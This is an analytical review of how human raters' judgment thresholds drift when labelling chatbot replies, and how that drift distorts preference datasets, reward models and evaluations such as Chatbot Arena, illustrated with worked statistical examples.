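Laboratory participants know that someone is studying them, and nobody gets hurt if they miss a target. Records can show what professionals do when their decisions have consequences, and they cover months of work and enough cases to study rare events. Of 608 earlier publications on the vigilance decrement, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that studied it in real work. Two of the four, on air traffic radar and airport baggage screening, found no overall decline.

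The disadvantage of records is that nobody controls the conditions. If a queue puts the worst replies first, for example, a rater with a fixed threshold will flag fewer replies as her shift goes on, and a supervisor could easily mistake this for fatigue. Different causes do leave somewhat different patterns:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The change grows with time since the last break and fades after rest |
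| Settling in | Most of the change comes soon after a break, and it recurs after the next one |
| Learning | The change survives breaks and slows as the rater gains experience |
| Revised guidelines | Many raters change on the same date, however long they have been working |
| Case mix | The change follows the items, so reversing their order reverses it |
| Self-chosen breaks | The change shrinks or disappears when one compares sessions of equal length |

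Several of these causes can operate at once, and their patterns are not always distinct. Self-chosen breaks are especially hard to account for. Comparing sessions of equal length ensures that the same people contribute to every position, but it can't show how the people who stopped early would have performed if they had continued. They may have stopped because they noticed they were getting careless. The English readers' steady hit rate therefore applies to experts who can rest when they want to, and may not hold for raters with a fixed quota.

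The English pattern fits readers settling into a session at least as well as it fits fatigue. The recall rate fell by about 0.17 percentage points per ten cases over the first 40 cases, then by only about 0.05 per ten. Fatigue should build up during a session, so the decline should have continued at the same rate or accelerated. Learning can't account for much of the decline, because these experts read at least 5,000 cases a year and much of the change disappeared overnight. Since almost every woman screened is healthy, the readers' thresholds may also have been adjusting to a low base rate during each session.

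The cause matters because the standard remedy for fatigue is more breaks. British guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules limit continuous viewing of airport baggage to about 20 minutes. For mammography, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues instead recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption, because false alarms increase after each break. If people who label harmful replies drift in the same way, more frequent breaks would make them flag more replies overall. That could be worthwhile if missing a harmful reply is much worse than flagging a harmless one.

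## Evidence from preference datasets

Preference data could show threshold drift directly, but most published analyses measure inconsistency, such as a rater scoring the same reply 80 one week and 50 the next. Even many inconsistent ratings are not evidence of drift unless someone also checks the order and direction of the changes.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. PRISM (2024) contains scores out of 100 that people gave to chatbot replies during conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts. They judged how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer helpfully, on a scale from 0 to 100, so their scores apply to requests rather than replies.

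Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person had given to similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. Its 673 pairs of scores concern only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner also asks for the cat's injuries and decline. A rater who scores the more graphic prompt 20 points higher has made a sensible distinction. The paper's appendix classifies those scores as consistent, but the headline count includes them as inconsistent. About 106 of the 240 cases in that count are of this kind.

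The three pairs of prompts that differ only in wording are a better test. Within these pairs, 29% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

In PRISM, some people scored the same exchange more than once. One person scored a greeting and its polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs of scores for identical exchanges. They selected pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't show how often people contradict themselves. They attributed 25 of the pairs to raters who had no real preference about the content. This explanation is old in survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people often gave almost random answers when researchers asked them the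 same political question months apart.

The appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, where 55% of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. This suggests that many of the pairs contain different replies, which a careful rater may have good reason to score differently.

The 44 exact repeats are the closest thing in either dataset to a test for drift, but Ghafouri and colleagues report only the size of the differences between scores, not their direction. An analyst who knew which score in each pair came first could count how many scores rose and how many fell. An even split would suggest noise, while a split of 34 to 10 would be very unlikely by chance.

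### The filter that flipped harm labels

The paper's best-known result uses another measure of inconsistency, which the researchers calculated for each PluriHarms rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her scores

The analysis included a theme only if the rater had scored at least five prompts in it. A value well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The analysis then split the raters at the median, so the filter removes about half of them.

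In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's view of whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add the two comparisons together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half changed the label for 11.3% of prompts.

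The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half that difference, or 6.6 points.

Some labels would probably flip no matter which raters were removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a small change in the pool of raters can change the majority vote among five. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen halves of the raters would show how many of the 17 flips come from the filter.

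It is also doubtful that the measure captures inconsistency. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same theme. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 20 gets an inconsistency of 0, the best possible value. A rater who gives mild prompts a 20 and severe ones a 90, whatever the theme, gets a value near 1, although her standard is steady. In the researchers' statistical model, themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the measure and raters for only about a tenth. That fits this concern, because a theme whose prompts vary widely in severity would make almost everyone look inconsistent.

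The measure also gives the same value whatever order a rater saw the prompts in, and even a large drift would barely affect it. Suppose a rater's scores have a variance of 400 within a theme and 600 in random sets, so her inconsistency is 0.67. If she becomes steadily more lenient and her scores fall by 20 points over the session, both variances rise by about 33, because the prompts on each theme come up at random times. Her inconsistency is then 0.68. The filter result shows that harm labels depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, but it isn't evidence that anyone's threshold moved.

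### Replies judged singly and in pairs

Developers often prefer comparisons to single scores because they expect people to agree more readily on which reply is better than on how good each one is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey of research that supports this view. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this view on chatbot replies and found no clear advantage for comparisons.

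Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 pairs of replies from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022 and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person scored about 80 replies singly, from 1 to 5, and compared the same replies in pairs, where they could choose neither. Two people judged every pair. When the researchers converted the single scores into preferences, the two people agreed on 54% of the pairs, and they agreed on 59% when they compared the replies directly. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.38 for single scores and 0.40 for comparisons.

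People were not much more consistent with themselves. The preference implied by a person's single scores matched that person's direct choice for 60% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.50. Most of the mismatches involved ties:

| Single scores and direct choice | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 60% |
| A winner in one format and a tie in the other | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 12% |

Ties are common when raters score replies one at a time, because a five-point scale is coarse. Two replies get the same score whenever they fall between the same two cut-offs, even if the rater would notice a difference when comparing them side by side. A small shift in one cut-off can therefore create or remove a preference.

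The participants did the two tasks at different times, so some mismatches could come from drift between the sessions. Others may come from the change of format or from noise, and this experiment can't separate the three. Having some participants repeat a task in the same format would have shown how much disagreement arises without a change of format.

With other material, experts can agree more when they compare items than when they score them one at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on experts who made aesthetic judgments in both formats. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with single scores. The experts also used the single-score scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and between 10% and 81% of scores at either end of the scale. A comparison removes differences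 in overall strictness, because a strict expert is strict about both items. However, these differences are between experts and are not evidence that any one expert's threshold drifted.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely ask people to repeat a comparison of chatbot replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases (68%).

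Noise alone could easily produce this result. Suppose a rater picks her usual favourite 80% of the time and each choice is independent of the last. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The rater's preferences don't change in this example, but she still contradicts herself about a third of the time. Some of the 24 mismatches may not be contradictions, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time.

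Participants who had called an answer "much better" chose it again in 74% of 46 comparisons, compared with 59% of 29 for "slightly better". A difference in this direction is expected, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the clear ones for their reward model. Leaving out the slight preferences makes drift harder to study, because a small movement of the threshold changes close decisions first.

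People seem steadier when they describe replies than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the replies swapped. They gave the same overall similarity score in 16 of 24 cases, and no score changed by more than one point. The repeats came within the same session, so some participants may have remembered their first answers.

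The clearest sign of a shift over time comes from a task outside preference data. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrasing in research papers, including whether they found it annoying. The items came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats for each person. One annotator called 5.6% of the recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. If the items were equally annoying in both batches, this corresponds to a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations in the annotator's threshold.

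The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests that it jumped between the days rather than changing gradually. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, so knowledge of the results could have influenced the labels. On the hidden repeats, this annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. That fits a lower threshold, but two changes are far too few to confirm one. The other annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, as one would expect from noise.

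### Left or right

De Langis and colleagues tested whether people have a slot bias, a leaning toward one position, using 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, again from Anthropic's 2022 data. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, so that three people judged each pair, and randomly placed each reply on the left or the right. They found no sign that people favoured either position (p = 0.59).

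If the test used all of the roughly 2,940 valid choices, the split was about 50.5% to 49.5%, which makes an average lean of more than two or three percentage points unlikely. But opposite leanings cancel in an average. If half of the raters chose the left reply 60% of the time and the other half chose the right reply as often, the overall split would be even.

Ten choices per person are too few to identify individuals who are biased toward one side. By chance alone, about 33 of 300 unbiased people would choose the same side at least eight times out of ten. Ten choices are also too few to show whether a bias develops over a long shift. The interface may also have reduced any bias, since it blurred the text and made people move the mouse over it to read.

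Uneven choices between slots are evidence of slot bias only if items are assigned to slots at random. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, people preferred the reply in slot A in 43% of cases and the reply in slot B in 37%. But the slot-A replies also got higher scores when people rated each reply on its own, so they were probably better. In the aesthetics experiment, individual experts chose the item in slot A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. Either slot bias or better items in slot A could explain why all these rates are above half.

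*FiRE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate machine translation, tested language models for slot bias but not people, out of concern that people would remember a pair when they saw it again in the opposite order. Memory is a problem for repeated comparisons because it makes raters look more consistent than they are. But an analyst can measure slot bias without repeats if the positions are random, by comparing how often people choose each slot across pairs that they see only once, as de Langis and colleagues did.

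### What the datasets record

Whether anyone can test a dataset for drift depends on what its creators kept besides the labels.

| Information in the dataset | What it allows an analyst to test |
|---|---|
| Rater identifier | Whether one person's labels change, as distinct from a change in who is working |
| Time, or position in the session | Whether labels change with time on task, or from one month to the next |
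| Position of each reply | Whether raters favour one slot, and whether that leaning changes |
| Strength of preference, or ties | Whether raters come to use "much better" or "tie" more often |
| Model version | Whether replies changed at the same time as the labels |
| Repeated items | Whether a person now judges the same reply differently |

A single metadata field is seldom enough to identify threshold drift. Timestamps without rater identifiers can show that labels became stricter in March, but not whether the same raters became stricter or new raters joined. Even with both fields, the change could come from a new chatbot that wrote worse replies, which researchers can check only if the dataset also identifies the model.

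De Langis and colleagues point out that each comparison in Anthropic's data has a label from only one person, so the original labels can't show how much people disagree about the same pair. Their new data have three labels per pair and a detailed record of what each person read. With longer sessions, such a record could help distinguish a change of threshold from a change in how people read. People in that study skipped more words toward the end of replies, especially replies they rejected.

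Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, rewordings or timing information that their tests require. PluriHarms has an especially suitable design for studying time on task. All 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, each in a separate random order, and typically took 65 minutes for the whole session, including questionnaires. Since any prompt was equally likely to come early or late, a systematic change in scores over the session would have to come from the raters. Anyone who has the order in which each person saw the prompts could fit a simple model:

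score = prompt + rater + β × position + noise

Here β is the average change in score per item. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference in mean score between the first and last 50 positions would have a standard error of about 0.5 points for the whole group, so a shared drift of two points would be detectable. For a single rater, the standard error would be 5 points, and only a drift of ten points or more would be convincing. The example prompts that marked the ends of the scale, a question about the weather at 0 and a request about child trafficking at 100, may have helped keep scores steady.

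A search of arXiv for papers since 2025 found no reanalysis of a preference dataset by position in the session. The lack of such studies is not evidence that raters' thresholds stay fixed. An analysis by calendar date would be harder to interpret, because a project may change its models, instructions and raters over several months.

### Grading the evidence for drift

Preference datasets provide stronger direct evidence that raters are inconsistent than that their thresholds drift. Most of the evidence for drift comes from other tasks, such as reading mammograms, marking essays and labelling tweets. People who rate chatbot replies probably drift too, but the size and even the direction of their drift could differ.

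| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People often contradict themselves when they judge the same AI output again | Shown in preference data, though from small or selected samples |
| Single scores and comparisons often give different preferences | Shown in preference data, though time between the tasks may contribute |
| Raters favour the left or right reply on average | Tested with random positions in short sessions, and not found |
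| Individual raters become stricter or more lenient as they work | Carried over from other rating tasks |
| The mix and order of items move the threshold | Carried over from laboratory experiments and other labelling tasks |
| Stress or fatigue shifts many raters of chatbot replies in the same direction | Conjecture, from the hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk |
| Slot bias grows or reverses during a long session | Conjecture |

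## How a moving threshold changes preference data and reward models

We don't yet know how far raters' thresholds move while they judge chatbot replies, but we can calculate how a given shift would affect the data. The effect depends on what the raters record, because a shift that badly distorts approvals can leave a choice between two replies unchanged.

### Approvals

Let q be the quality of a reply as the rater perceives it, and θ(t) her threshold for approving a reply at time t. A higher θ means that she is stricter. If her judgments have logistic noise, the chance that she approves is

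P(approve) = σ(q − θ(t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Approval depends only on the difference between quality q and the threshold θ, so we can't tell from approvals alone whether the threshold fell by 0.3 or quality rose by 0.3.

Suppose raters judge one model this week and its successor next week. The two models are equally good, with q = 0, but the raters' threshold falls from 0 to −0.3 between the weeks. The old model gets 50% approval and the new one 57%, a false gain of 7 points. With 1,000 replies per model, the standard error of the difference is only about 2 points, so the gain would easily be statistically significant. Collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident in the false gain. Even a slightly worse successor, with q = −0.2, would get 52% and appear to be an improvement.

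The same shift changes the approval rate less when raters already approve almost everything. If approval starts at 88%, lowering the threshold by 0.3 raises it only to 91%.

Suppose the developer shuffles the 2,000 replies and has raters judge half of them each week. The expected approval rate is then about 54% for both models. By chance, one model will have a few more of its replies judged in the lenient week, but the resulting error in the comparison is typically less than 0.2 points, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Random interleaving doesn't reduce the drift, but it makes the drift unrelated to which model wrote the reply, so the drift adds noise to the comparison instead of bias.

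The same reasoning applies to a reward model trained on approvals. Drift unrelated to the content of the replies shifts every score by about the same amount, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't affect the chatbot's training. But if the new model writes shorter replies and all its ratings come from the lenient week, the reward model can fit the labels by giving short replies an extra 0.3. Under the ideal formula for the trained policy, this multiplies the odds of a short reply against an equally good long one by 1.35 if the penalty λ is 1, and by about 20 if λ is 0.1.

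### Forced choices

When a rater compares two replies side by side, she judges both at the same time, so her threshold cancels:

(qA − θ) − (qB − θ) = qA − qB

A leaning toward one position doesn't cancel. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes position bias as the typical response bias of forced-choice tasks, whereas tasks with one item at a time can show criterion bias. If reply A is on the left and the rater leans toward the left by an amount b, then

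P(A over B) = σ(qA − qB + b)

If b drifts from 0 to 0.3, she chooses the left reply 57% of the time when both replies are equally good. A developer who always showed the new model on the left would see the same false gain as with approvals.

When positions are random, slot bias helps each reply half the time. Suppose A is better by one point, so an unbiased rater would choose it 73.1% of the time. A rater with a slot bias of 0.3 would choose it 72.7% of the time, and one with a large bias of 1 would choose it 69% of the time. With random positions, slot bias therefore flattens preferences only mildly. The test of slot bias in chatbot comparisons found no average lean, although its sessions were short.

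Slot bias can also change from trial to trial without showing up in an average. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, had people practise listening tasks with feedback after each answer. On forced-choice tasks, people didn't consistently favour one answer, but they leaned toward whichever had been correct on previous trials. This habit weakened with practice, which accounted for at least 13% of the apparent improvement on one forced-choice task. A rater whose slot bias fades could likewise appear to be getting better at telling replies apart. But most raters don't get feedback after every comparison, so they may not develop this habit.

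### Ties and strength grades

Allowing ties brings back a cut-off, this time on the difference between the replies. In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to notice. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies it to votes on chatbots, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) to training. If A leads B by Δ and the tie threshold is η, then

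P(A wins) = σ(Δ − η) and P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − η)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The table shows what happens if A's true lead is 1 and the rater's tie threshold doubles. The last two columns give the lead that a basic Bradley-Terry model would estimate if the developer dropped the ties or counted each as half a win for both sides.

| Tie threshold η | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated lead, ties dropped | Estimated lead, ties split |
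|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.80 |

As the rater becomes readier to call a tie, A's apparent lead grows if the developer drops ties and shrinks if the developer splits them. This result depends on Rao and Kupper's model of how ties arise. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a rival model, published by Davidson in 1970, in which a general tendency to call ties doesn't affect the odds between A and B when there is a winner. Dropping ties would be harmless under Davidson's model, but a developer who does so is assuming that raters fit it, which may be wrong.

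Strength grades work similarly, but with more cut-offs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models a rater who reports "slightly better" or "significantly better" depending on which cut-offs the score difference passes. If she lowers her cut-off for "significantly better", some pairs she used to call "better" move up a grade, but her choice of winner stays the same.

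How much this drift matters depends on the training method. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ones. One, which Meta tried for its Llama 2 models, sets how far the preferred response's score must lead for each grade, such as 2 points for "better" and 3 for "significantly better". A drift of one grade requires an extra point of lead to reach the same training loss. Another method gives stronger preferences more weight. If three raters in four choose A and all votes count equally, A's fitted lead is 1.1, but if a change of grade doubles the weight of A's votes, the lead becomes 1.8. The third method turns each grade into a target probability, such as 85% for "better" and 95% for "significantly better". A drift from "better" to "significantly better" raises the fitted lead from 1.7 to 2.9.

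Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the cut-offs from the data, so they don't have to guess how far apart the grades are. But they estimate only one set of cut-offs for the whole dataset. If raters' cut-offs move halfway through the project, the estimates fall between the old and new ones, and some of the change is mistaken for a difference between the replies.

### Ratings turned into pairs

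Developers sometimes convert single ratings into comparisons, and these look like forced choices in the finished dataset. But if a rater scored reply A at time t and reply B at time s, the difference between her ratings reflects

[qA − θ(t)] − [qB − θ(s)] = qA − qB − [θ(t) − θ(s)]

The threshold cancels only if it was the same for both replies. Suppose replies A and B are equally good, each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater was more lenient by 0.3 when she scored A than when she scored B. Then A gets the higher score 58% of the time. Replies scored in lenient sessions also have an advantage when the developer picks the best of several replies to a prompt.

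Pairing only ratings from the same session removes most of this error, although shifting cut-offs can still create or remove ties. If different people rated A and B, the difference in their strictness adds another error of the same form, even if neither rater's cut-offs drift.

### Why drift makes raters look less discerning

Interleaving protects a comparison of two models from bias, but the labels still lose information. Suppose a rater's threshold varies around its average with a standard deviation of s, and her impressions have noise with a standard deviation of 1. She approves a reply if her impression exceeds the threshold of the moment. For the labels, it makes no difference whether the impression was unusually low or the threshold unusually high. If the two vary independently, their variances add up, and the total noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). Since d′ measures the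 distance between two kinds of reply in units of noise,

measured d′ = true d′ / √(1 + s²)

With a true d′ of 2.0, the measured value falls to 1.94 when the threshold varies by s = 0.25, to 1.79 at s = 0.5, and to 1.41 at s = 1. Statisticians call this kind of loss "attenuation". The formula assumes that the thresholds follow a normal distribution, but a threshold that jumps between two values has a similar effect.

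In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) confirmed the loss in simulations. Their simulated decision-makers all had the same true sensitivity, but the standard formula gave a d′ of 1.09 when the threshold was steady and a lower value when it fluctuated. The formula for c still recovered the average threshold accurately when the threshold fluctuated.

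Some evidence suggests that people's thresholds vary enough to matter. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, tested people's memory for groups of words and concluded that noise in the threshold was "not trivial in magnitude". Remembering words differs from rating replies, though both require people to keep a standard in mind.

If the drift is slow, the loss depends on the period an analyst examines. A threshold that moves over a day may hardly change within ten minutes, so labels from those ten minutes would give nearly the true d′, while the day's pooled labels would give a lower value. The loss also depends on the units. In the logistic formula for approvals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a threshold that varies by 0.5 on that scale flattens differences by only about 4%.

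### What flattened scores do to a reward model

Suppose two replies differ in quality by two standard deviations of rating noise, and the developer compares ratings from separate sessions. With a steady threshold, the better reply gets the higher rating 92% of the time. If the threshold varies between sessions with s = 0.5, this falls to 90%. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then learn a score difference of 2.2 instead of 2.5.

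If all score differences shrink by the same proportion, the effect on training is easy to reverse. In the formula for the ideal policy, the score appears only as score/λ, so multiplying every score by 0.9 has the same effect as dividing λ by 0.9. Developers commonly rescale rewards anyway, according to Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect this choice because the ranking stays the same.

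Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. If raters' thresholds vary a lot when they judge tactless remarks but little when they judge bomb-making instructions, the reward model will learn small score differences for the first and large ones for the second. Rescaling all the scores can't correct this because it changes both by the same factor.

Razin and colleagues proved that small differences between a reward model's scores can slow training even if the model ranks every reply correctly. If the scores vary little among the replies that the chatbot is likely to write, the training algorithm gets little indication of how to change the chatbot. The researchers also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. One reward model ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave them similar scores. The chatbot improved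 much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about 60–65% of the chatbot's own replies correctly but gave them more widely spread scores.

However, their low-variance model was an extreme case. They proved that training time grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A threshold that varies by half a standard deviation reduces the variance by about 20%, which raises this lower bound by only 8%. The loss of information in the labels probably matters more at that size, since the developer would need about 25% more labels to estimate the same difference equally well.

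### When raters start to value different things

Forced choice protects against changes in a rater's strictness but not against changes in her taste. Quality as the rater perceives it combines several features, and she may start to weigh them differently. If accuracy and warmth are the only features, then

q = a × accuracy + w × warmth

Suppose reply A is one unit more accurate than reply B, and B is one unit warmer. The rater's weight on accuracy, a, stays at 1, but her weight on warmth, w, rises from 0.5 at the start of the session to 1.5 by the end. A goes from leading by 0.5 to trailing by 0.5, and the rate at which she chooses A falls from 62% to 38%. This can happen even if her threshold for approval stays fixed and she has no slot bias.

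The same could happen with length or caution. After reading many rambling replies, a rater may come to prefer short ones, and after a warning about unsafe advice she may start to favour replies with disclaimers. Unlike a drift in slot bias, a drift in taste has an effect that depends on the content of the replies. In the warmth example, the rater's choices would change a lot for pairs that differ in warmth but not for pairs that are equally warm.

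### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparison task itself, or carry over from other work if the same people also label violent or abusive material for safety projects. The evidence of strain is much better for people who do such safety work than for people who compare chatbot replies.

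Their calculation follows such a shift through the whole training process. If p₀ is the usual chance that raters prefer a reply, f is the share of labels that they give under strain, and strain adds δ to that chance, the data will contain an average preference of

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits this preference exactly must change the score difference by

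Δr = ln[p̄ / (1 − p̄)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

which is about 0.12 here. Training the chatbot then multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(Δr/λ), so the effect grows as the penalty λ weakens. One such pair hardly matters, but a chatbot could change noticeably if the shift favoured the same style in thousands of conversations.

Correlation among raters enters through a separate formula. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation within a group, they provide about as much information as

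N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent raters. That is how 1,000 raters in groups of 200 came to be worth only about 48 when ρ was 0.1. With a ρ of 0.2, they would be worth 25. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of 3 points, but it makes the shift harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels, an estimated preference near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. With the equivalent of 48, the standard error is 7 points, more than twice the size of the shift.

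Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that their values of f, δ and ρ are illustrative and their hypothesis is untested. The result also depends on how strain affects judgment. Their formula adds the same δ to every probability, so a preference of 0.90 would become 0.93, which requires the score difference to change by 0.39. If strain instead moved the perceived difference by a fixed amount, large enough to turn 0.50 into 0.65, the score difference at 0.90 would change by only about 0.10.

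The arithmetic is still useful because it applies to any shared drift in taste. It also shows a weakness in the usual test of a reward model, which checks whether the model predicts comparisons held out of training. If those comparisons come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same shift, and the model scores higher for reproducing it.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

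There is much firmer evidence on how people's standards change as chatbots improve. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people write a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so model updates could not explain a change in the verdicts on a pair.

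For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month and averaged 17% over the period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. If the perceived quality of the better reply follows a normal curve, this increase corresponds to a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations in the voters' threshold in a little over five months.

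Choices between the two replies were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% confidence interval for the change over more than seven months runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. This pattern would be expected if a shared threshold affects absolute judgments but cancels in comparisons. The choices were less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell at first and then partly recovered, but those early months had few votes.

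The rise also appears within the records of the same voters, at 1.9 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so experience on the site can't be the only cause either. The records identify voters by network address, so one recorded voter may sometimes be several people.

Changes in the prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. If people brought harder problems to the site, unchanged models would fail more often. Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts, which reduced the rise only from 1.7 to 1.6 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question, the rise was still 1.3 points. But the records don't include the text of the prompts, so the difficulty ratings may have missed some changes. Closer reading could also produce the same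 votes as a higher threshold, since someone who notices more errors will reject more replies even if their threshold hasn't changed.

The direction of the shift matches the laboratory experiments without feedback, in which people widened a category as its members became rarer. As chatbots improved, bad replies should have become rarer, and voters, who got no feedback on their verdicts, called more of the remaining borderline replies bad. The shift was slow, and seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so a brief contrast effect is an unlikely cause. However, the average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line over the period, so these data can't show whether the change came from better models or from something else that grew over the same months.

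### The loop in repeated training

Developers usually train a chatbot in rounds. They collect judgments of its current replies, train it on them, and then collect judgments of the improved version. If raters' thresholds respond to what they have seen, each round changes the standard that raters apply in the next. Suppose each round improves the replies by one point, and compare three ways in which raters might respond:

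| Raters' threshold for approval | Approval in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Apparent improvement over the two later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 50% | 73% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Rises by 0.8 per round | 50% | 55% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Falls by 0.3 per round | 50% | 79% | 93% | 2.6 |

In the second row, a reward model trained on the approvals from all three rounds would rate the newest replies 0.4 higher than the oldest, instead of 2 higher. It would therefore reward the chatbot much less for the improvements. Chatbot Arena as a whole resembled this row. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, but "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

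The two laboratory effects would produce different feedback loops in harm labelling. If raters widen "harmful" as harmful replies become rare, they will flag milder replies, and the developer will train the chatbot to avoid those too. Once those become rare, raters may widen the category again. Without an outside standard, the chatbot could become more cautious with every round. If raters instead grow reluctant to use the label, they will miss more of the remaining harmful replies. Training then discourages such replies less, and they may become more common until raters start to flag them again. This loop limits itself, but it can settle at a level where some harmful replies persist. Both loops are extrapolations from short experiments, and nobody has demonstrated either in chatbot training.

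Records from real projects are compatible with a loop but don't prove one. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply, while "significantly better" became less common. The paper attributes this to the model improving, so that raters increasingly had to choose between two good replies. That is plausible, but the same trend would appear if raters had begun to require a larger difference before using the stronger grades. The project also added new raters during collection.

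*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a chatbot was improved over repeated rounds in production. Its reward models correctly predicted only about 55–60% of the preferences in later, unseen batches from one kind of conversation and 50–55% from another. Guessing would get 50%. Training on a new batch improved predictions for that batch but did not noticeably help with earlier ones. The team concluded that each batch contains relatively distinct preferences. New replies, different users and drifting raters could all contribute to these differences.

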